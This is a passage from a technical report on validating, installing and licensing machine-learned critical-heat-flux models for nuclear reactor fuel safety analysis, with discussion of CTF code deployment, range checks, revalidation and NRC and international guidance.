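If a correlation makes CHF proportional to the diameter raised to the power −0.5, a reviewer can see that CHF will fall smoothly as the diameter grows. Nobody can learn this by reading a network's 2,337 weights. Staff have usually accepted an account of how a formula was developed and the reasons for its main elements, so an applicant with a network needs something equivalent.

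Part of the credibility case can describe how the engineer developed the network, including the inputs and the reasons for them, the source data, the retrained layers, the scaling, the stopping rule and the number of alternatives tried. The choice of inputs deserves the most attention. Kaizer and colleagues list pressure, local mass flux, local quality, heated diameter and grid spacing among the usual inputs for pressurised-water reactors. They also cite work suggesting that the distance from the start of boiling matters more than heated length, which many tube networks use as an input.

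This history explains why the engineer chose the network, but not how the network behaves. To check its behaviour, the engineer can evaluate it on a fine grid covering the expected domain. With five inputs and twenty values of each, the grid requires 3.2 million predictions, which is manageable for a small network. A program can then search the predictions for negative values, sudden jumps and trends in the wrong direction. Finding none is evidence that the network behaves reasonably, but not that it is accurate, since smooth predictions can be wrong everywhere.

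Another option is a hybrid model, in which a network corrects a base formula and the engineer caps the correction at, say, 20% of the formula's prediction. Where the formula predicts 2,000 kW/m², the hybrid must stay between 1,600 and 2,400 kW/m². The reviewer can understand the formula in the usual way and knows how far the network can depart from it. The cap doesn't limit the formula's own error, and it may prevent the network from correcting a large one.

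### How much validation can settle

Kaizer and colleagues' approach is favourable to learned models in principle. They treat even established CHF formulas as data-driven, borrow terms such as "training data" from machine learning, and don't insist on a particular mathematical form. Kaizer told the safeguards committee that, with some adjustment of the levels, the framework would suit any data-driven model. On this view, rejecting a network because nobody can interpret its weights would hold it to a standard that correlations have never had to meet.

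The counterargument is that validation tests a model at a limited number of points, and how wrong it can be between them depends on the type of model. A formula with five constants can change little between neighbouring tests, so if it is badly wrong somewhere, it will usually be wrong over a wide area, where a test is likely to reveal the error. A network can be accurate at every test and still predict badly in a small region. If the engineer draws 60 independent tests at random and that region covers 2% of the conditions they are drawn from, there is a 30% chance that every test misses it.

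The draft partly addresses this. It says the exact form of a model should matter little only if the data cover the expected range, the model has all the necessary inputs, and the form is logical, meaning it has no discontinuities or unreasonable values between the data. It also notes that developers often choose coefficients to get the right trends instead of the smallest error. Ordinary network training puts the smallest error first, unless the engineer adds a penalty for unphysical behaviour.

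Most models in the international tube benchmark showed no obvious overfitting, which is fairly reassuring. But they were trained on thousands of tube measurements, while a channel model has a few hundred target tests. It therefore seems right to accept learned models in principle but to expect more evidence on trends and data density than staff have usually accepted for formulas. The extra calculations cost little compared with new experiments.

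### A framework for machine-learned models

By the 2019 meeting, two subcommittees of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) were working to extend the CHF framework to data-driven models in general. Kaizer said that one participant was already using it in manufacturing. In an undated abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he describes later work by ASME's machine learning subcommittee, VVUQ-70.

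The proposed framework covers only models that predict physical values, which would include CHF. It starts from axioms, meaning basic statements that must be true of any credible model, and the assessor asks whether the applicant can reasonably demonstrate each one. Kaizer chose axioms because a list based on experience may miss new kinds of error, the objection the safeguards committee had raised. Starting from axioms should make omissions easier to spot, but the result will still be incomplete if an axiom is missing.

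He also treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than the current data show. Pretraining might fit the same description, since a network trained on tubes has information that the channel tests don't contain, but the abstract doesn't cover this. If the subcommittee allowed such credit, an applicant would still need channel measurements to show that what the network learned from tubes holds in channels.

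## Installing the model, monitoring it and gaining approval

A safety limit applies only to one set of weights running in one version of the flow code. Engineers usually train a network in one program and analyse the reactor in another, so the installed model can differ from the one they tested. Later, someone may run it for conditions or fuel that the tests didn't cover.

### Moving a network into a reactor code

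Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, installed three networks in CTF, the subchannel code used for the bundle tests. They knew of no earlier publication of a learned critical heat flux (CHF) model inside a thermal-hydraulics code. One network predicted CHF directly, and the other two corrected the Biasi and Bowring formulas. Each had five inputs, including inlet subcooling, seven hidden layers and 9,595 adjustable weights.

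The team trained the networks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but most of CTF is in Fortran. The transfer took four steps:

1. Export the trained weights and, in a separate file, the scaling of the inputs.
2. Load both files once, at the start of a CTF run.
3. Repeat the network's arithmetic in Fortran.
4. Compare the results with TensorFlow's at a set of reference points.

The two versions differed by an average of 0.000004 kW/m², which is negligible because the lowest CHF in the tube file is 50 kW/m². A thousand predictions took less than 8 milliseconds, so a bundle with 1,728 nodes would need about 14 milliseconds per pass.

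This comparison can catch swapped inputs and wrong units. It is more convincing if the engineer also reports the largest difference and includes points near the edge of each input's range. If the scaling is in its own file, someone could install new weights and forget to replace the scaling. The code would then run normally but give wrong answers. A checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of both files, would let the program reject a mismatched pair.

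### Rerunning the tests inside the code

Matching outputs show that the arithmetic is right, but CTF could still supply the wrong inputs. The team therefore modelled 2,458 held-out tube tests in CTF and used it to calculate the flow. Fewer than 10% of the runs failed to converge. These runs also failed with the ordinary formulas, so the networks probably weren't the cause, but the results don't cover those cases.

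| | Mean error | Share of errors above 10% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi formula | 20.55% | 34.17% | 4,630% |
| Bowring formula | 8.98% | 31.05% | 109% |
| Network alone | 3.31% | 4.27% | 68% |
| Hybrid Biasi | 5.50% | 10.52% | 4,446% |
| Hybrid Bowring | 2.90% | 3.19% | 607% |

The mean errors exclude each model's 12 largest errors. The hybrid Bowring model was the best on average, but its worst prediction was about seven times the measured CHF. Neither the Bowring formula nor the plain network made an error nearly that large. For the hybrid Biasi model, including the largest error alone would raise the mean error by nearly 2 percentage points. These extreme overpredictions occurred at low CHF, where the surface can tolerate the least heat.

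The hybrid Biasi model's outliers seem to follow those of the Biasi formula, which Furlong and colleagues attribute to conditions outside the formula's valid range. A range check for a hybrid model therefore has to cover both the base formula and the network.

The second test used 224 dryout experiments that a British team published in 1967. None of them is in the public tube file, and all lie within the convex hull of the training data. The plain network's mean error was 7.76%, more than twice its error on the first test. The hybrid Biasi model had been the least accurate of the three learned models on the first test but was the most accurate on this one, with a mean error of 3.64%. Some of the error may come from the experiments, because the thermocouples located dryout only to within 8 to 30 cm. Even so, having test points inside the hull didn't guarantee the accuracy seen on familiar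 data sources.

The ordinary formulas also returned a CHF of zero in 18 of the 224 cases, and the team doesn't know why. CTF replaces negative predictions from the Biasi formula with zero, which is conservative but can hide a fault. It would be better if CTF also recorded the original value and issued a warning.

### Behaviour in transients

Each run simulated 20 seconds, long enough for the flow to settle, and the team scored only the final state. A safety analysis also covers transients, such as the loss of a coolant pump, in which the margin can shrink within seconds. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which guides the agency's reviewers, calls for tests over the entire range of conditions in the transient, and steady tube tests don't meet that standard.

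Inlet-based models don't account for the time water takes to travel up the channel. At 4 m/s, water takes almost a second to climb a 3.66 m channel. If the inlet temperature changes during that second, the network will use the new temperature for water that entered at the old one. Furlong and colleagues acknowledge that the heat balance method is similarly inaccurate in fast transients. The six models now distributed with CTF avoid this error because they use local or semilocal inputs, although their bundle tests were also steady-state.

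Feedback can also cause problems, because CTF uses the predicted CHF to determine how heat leaves the surface, which affects the surface temperature. If the prediction jumps between neighbouring conditions, the code may switch back and forth between modes of heat transfer from one time step to the next. An engineer can check for this by repeating a transient with smaller time steps and a finer mesh. If the lowest departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) or the peak temperature changes noticeably, the calculation isn't yet reliable.

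The bundle assessment could not have revealed such feedback, because Furlong and colleagues calculated CHF after CTF had solved for the flow. The same 72 cases therefore failed to converge whichever CHF model they used.

### Checks on every prediction

Once the model is installed, the code can run four checks before accepting a prediction:

1. Do the validation tests cover this fuel design, including its spacer grids?
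2. Is every input within the permitted range of both the network and any base formula?
3. Are there validation tests at similar conditions?
4. Is the model's stated uncertainty below a set level?

For the second check, under the NRC guidance, the code should stop with an error message when an input is out of range, unless an independent reviewer checks the inputs instead. In *Practical Considerations for Application of AI/ML* (2023), Scott Sidener, chief data scientist at the reactor vendor Westinghouse, advises engineers to go further and "always assume the model is extrapolating", because no dataset can cover the whole input space when there are many inputs. He also recommends monitoring the inputs for drift and anomalies.

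The third check needs a sensible threshold. With local inputs, 99% of the tube measurements that Furlong and colleagues used have another tube measurement within a scaled distance of 0.219, but the median bundle point is 0.692 from its nearest tube measurement. An alarm set at 0.219 would go off for more than half of the bundle points, and engineers would soon ignore it. The distance to the nearest bundle validation test is more informative.

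In the international benchmark, Le Corre and colleagues instead measured how much the volume of the training data's convex hull grew when they added each blind test. The growth is larger for points farther outside the hull but zero for any point inside it, so this measure misses gaps in the data inside the hull.

A check that wrongly flags only 1% of predictions will still produce about 17 false alarms per pass on a bundle with 1,728 nodes. Engineers can deal with this by looking first at flagged nodes with small margins.

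When a prediction fails a check, the code can instead use a correlation that the regulator has already approved for that fuel. The code should stop if the conditions are also outside the correlation's own permitted range. A log should record the versions of the code, weights, scaling and base formula, along with every failed check and the code's response.

### An out-of-range corner channel

Suppose engineers have validated a transferred model for channels with heated diameters of up to 16 mm, and its DNBR limit is 1.20. The fallback is an approved correlation that covers diameters of up to 25 mm and has a limit of 1.30. The analysis reaches a corner channel with a heated diameter of 22.7 mm and an actual heat flux of 1,100 kW/m². The code proceeds as follows:

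1. The fuel design is on the approved list, so the first check passes.
2. The diameter is above 16 mm, so the range check fails.
3. If diameters in the reference data have a standard deviation of 3 mm, the channel is at least (22.7 − 16) ÷ 3 = 2.2 standard deviations from any validation test. The distance check fails too.
4. The code rejects the transferred model's prediction of 1,650 kW/m², which would have given a DNBR of 1.50.
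5. The approved correlation predicts 1,375 kW/m², for a DNBR of 1.25. This is below the correlation's limit of 1.30, so the channel doesn't have enough margin.

An analyst who changed the correlation but kept the transferred model's limit of 1.20 would have passed this channel. Resetting the diameter to 16 mm to get past the range check would also be unsafe, because it would raise the predicted CHF by about 19% under the lookup table's diameter correction.

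With two models in use, the code should find the weakest spot by dividing each DNBR by the limit for the model that produced it, because the lowest DNBR no longer identifies that spot. Suppose another channel is in range and has a DNBR of 1.22 from the transferred model. Its DNBR is lower than the corner's, but it meets its limit with a ratio of 1.02, while the corner falls short at 0.96.

Switching models can also create an artificial jump in the prediction when conditions cross the boundary during a transient. Using the lower of the two predictions near the boundary would make the jump smaller but reduce the margin somewhat.

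The fallback could be needed often. If the permitted range were based on the tube data, a third of the points in the bundle assessment would fall outside it because of their diameter. Those points would use the older correlation, and much of the new model's benefit would be lost. The proper solution is to test wider channels rather than simply widen the permitted range.

### Why alarms miss conditional shift

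Range, distance and uncertainty alarms all work from the model's inputs. They therefore can't respond to a feature that the inputs leave out.

Suppose two bundles have the same pressure, mass flux, quality and diameter at some node, but different spacer grids. Five networks predict between 1,980 and 2,020 kW/m² for both. The true critical heat flux is 2,000 kW/m² in the first bundle and 1,600 in the second, where the networks overpredict by about 25%. Because the inputs are identical, the prediction and its stated uncertainty are the same for both bundles, so any alarm threshold that accepts the first will also accept the second.

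Diameter can cause the same problem even though it is an input, because it means different things for tubes and bundles. A bundle channel with a heated diameter of 11.8 mm passes the range check as if it were an 11.8 mm tube.

This is why the first of the four checks concerns the fuel design. The engineer has to list the features that matter but aren't model inputs, such as the type of grid, and state which versions of each the tests covered. The code can then reject any other design, even if its flow conditions look ordinary.

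Sidener recommends continuous performance monitoring, and comparing predictions with measurements would detect conditional shift directly, but an operating reactor provides no CHF measurements. The NRC guidance treats plant data mostly as supporting evidence, because plant instruments usually don't measure in enough detail to test a specific model.

New rig tests are the practical alternative, but a few tests will reveal only large shifts. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8%, a control chart that averages five independent tests, with its alarm set at three standard errors, would not raise an alarm until the average was off by about 11%. Monitoring works better where outcomes are routinely observed, for example when a model predicts battery life and the batteries eventually wear out.

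### What should trigger revalidation

In its guidance, the NRC asks applicants to test the frozen version of the model that they submit. It warns that even small changes can affect seemingly unrelated results.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New fuel, grid or heating pattern | Show that existing tests cover it, or run new tests and recalculate the limit |
| New target measurements | Test the frozen model on them before using any for training |
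| Retraining | Treat the result as a new model and validate it on data that its training didn't use |
| New flow code or new settings | Rerun the validation tests in the new version and recalculate the limit |
| New base formula in a hybrid | Retrain the correction, then validate the hybrid again |

New target measurements can show how the installed model performs only if the engineer tests the model on them before using them for training.

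Retraining creates a new model even if the data and design stay the same. Furlong and colleagues installed only one of each tube model's 20 trained versions in CTF, so they tested that version separately instead of relying on the average error of all 20.

Changes to a base formula are easy to overlook. When the team first installed the hybrids, it also changed CTF's Biasi and Bowring functions from direct substitution to the heat balance method, because the networks had learned to correct heat-balance predictions. Suppose the measured CHF is 1,000 kW/m² and the formula gives 1,100 by heat balance and 1,300 by direct substitution. The network learns a correction of −100. If a later version of the code returned to direct substitution, the unchanged network would still subtract 100, and the hybrid would predict 1,200 kW/m², which is 20% too high.

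A fault in the old formula can also make a hybrid model that relies on it unusable. Furlong and colleagues left the hybrid Biasi model out of their bundle assessment because of an unresolved problem with CTF's Biasi correlation.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model's weights change only when engineers release a new version, while a continuously learning model updates its weights as data arrive. Continuous learning lets the model adapt to a change in the plant, but its safety limit is based on errors it made with earlier weights. The model may also train on measurements that engineers could have used to test it.

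Continuous learning is of little use for CHF, because new measurements come only from occasional test campaigns. It makes more sense for monitoring a bridge, where inspections regularly provide new labels. Even there, engineers can train an updated model in the background and install it only after it passes a test.

Updating a frozen network may still require a substantial review. The NRC guidance lets reviewers examine only the changes if nothing new undermines the earlier approval. While drafting the companion guide for developers, NRC staff added a graded approach so that small changes would need less work. A revised formula can suit this approach well if the change affects only one region. But fine-tuning a network on a few dozen new tests may alter all of its weights, and therefore its predictions everywhere. An applicant who wants a limited review would have to compare the old and new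 versions across the whole application domain.

### US rules and guidance in late 2026

The NRC has no separate approval process for AI. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, the agency evaluates AI tools within the activities it already regulates. A learned CHF model therefore has to meet the same binding requirements as a correlation. These include the fuel-protection criterion and the quality-assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations.

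Two guidance documents cover methods for analysing transients and accidents. As NRC (2006) explained when issuing them, Regulatory Guide 1.203 is for the developers of such methods, and the review guidance quoted above is for the agency's staff. Neither is binding. The review guidance contains several expectations that bear on a transferred model:

- The documentation gives the origin of each empirical relationship and the limits within which it applies. For a transferred model, the origin would naturally include the tube data, the pretraining and the fine-tuning.
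- Tests use the same code options as the plant analysis.
- Tests compare predictions with all the important measured quantities, to show that a good result doesn't come from errors that cancel, as mixing and CHF errors can in a bundle.

A model that is accepted in general may still need to be justified for a particular use. For example, an NRC guide on emergency cooling states that even the models it lists as acceptable need justification for the specific plant.

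The NRC has also studied whether its rules suit AI. It reports that an assessment published in October 2024 examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found the existing framework "generally sufficient". *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the assessment identified potential gaps in 71 guides. Of the assessment's eight categories, "special computations" seems the closest to a CHF model. The assessment recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and documenting computations. The working group considered new binding rules one of the less desirable ways to fill the gaps.

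More specific work has begun with condition monitoring, which tracks the health of plant equipment. Slides from NRC (2026) describe basing the level of scrutiny on the importance of the component, the function of the monitoring, the consequences of a failure and the maturity of the technology. A framework for machine-learned monitoring was still in development in May. The same factors would point to close scrutiny of the CHF model, because it helps set a fuel safety limit and the technology is new.

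In October 2026, the NRC amended its regulations so that applicants can use evidence from government demonstration reactors to license commercial ones. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule lets evidence from one setting count in another if the applicant accounts for the differences. It isn't about AI, but the same logic suits transfer learning well.

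Other parts of the framework are changing too. In June, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which describes an acceptable way to evaluate changes to certain facilities after licensing (NRC, 2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal to change how the agency licenses reactors. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* presents the proposal as part of a wholesale revision of the regulations. Proposals are not binding, but an applicant with a long project should expect the rules to change.

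### Principles and rules elsewhere

The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. The NRC describes them as points to consider for safe and secure use, so they don't replace national requirements. The Nuclear Energy Agency has brought regulators, plant operators and technologists together to work through a mock safety case. According to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, the example was a system that detects anomalies in live plant data, which is a different task from setting a fuel limit.

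Aviation regulators have described in more detail what a machine-learning case should contain. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that the data represent them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Neither document is binding. NASA's standard for models and simulations covers the pedigree of a model's data, its validation and its history of use, all of which are useful to check for a pretrained network.

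The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use. It would be hard to argue that tube data alone meet this requirement for a bundle model. But the Act's high-risk category covers safety components used in supplying electricity, which may not include a model that engineers use only for analysis before the reactor runs.

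### Has a regulator approved such a model?

Public documents don't show whether any regulator has approved a transferred or purely learned model for a safety limit. The NRC's main pages on AI mention no such approval, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because reviews of vendors' fuel methods often involve proprietary reports.

Tatli, Sung and colleagues (2026) report in *Utilization of AI/ML Technologies for Fuel Thermal-Hydraulic Methodology Development in Westinghouse* that Westinghouse's machine-learning methods for predicting CHF in pressurised-water reactor fuel are under development. Framatome, another fuel vendor, entered three models in the international tube benchmark, and the NRC entered one. Taking part shows interest and technical ability, but it isn't a step in licensing. Le Corre and colleagues list "Assessment for reactor safety analysis" with a question mark in their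 plans for the benchmark's second phase.

An early applicant will therefore have few precedents to follow. Dennis observes that without specific guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether a case is complete. He recommends meeting the regulator before applying and sharing draft reports. For a transferred CHF model, meetings held before the vendor pays for the bundle tests could settle how to treat the tube data and which changes would require a new review.
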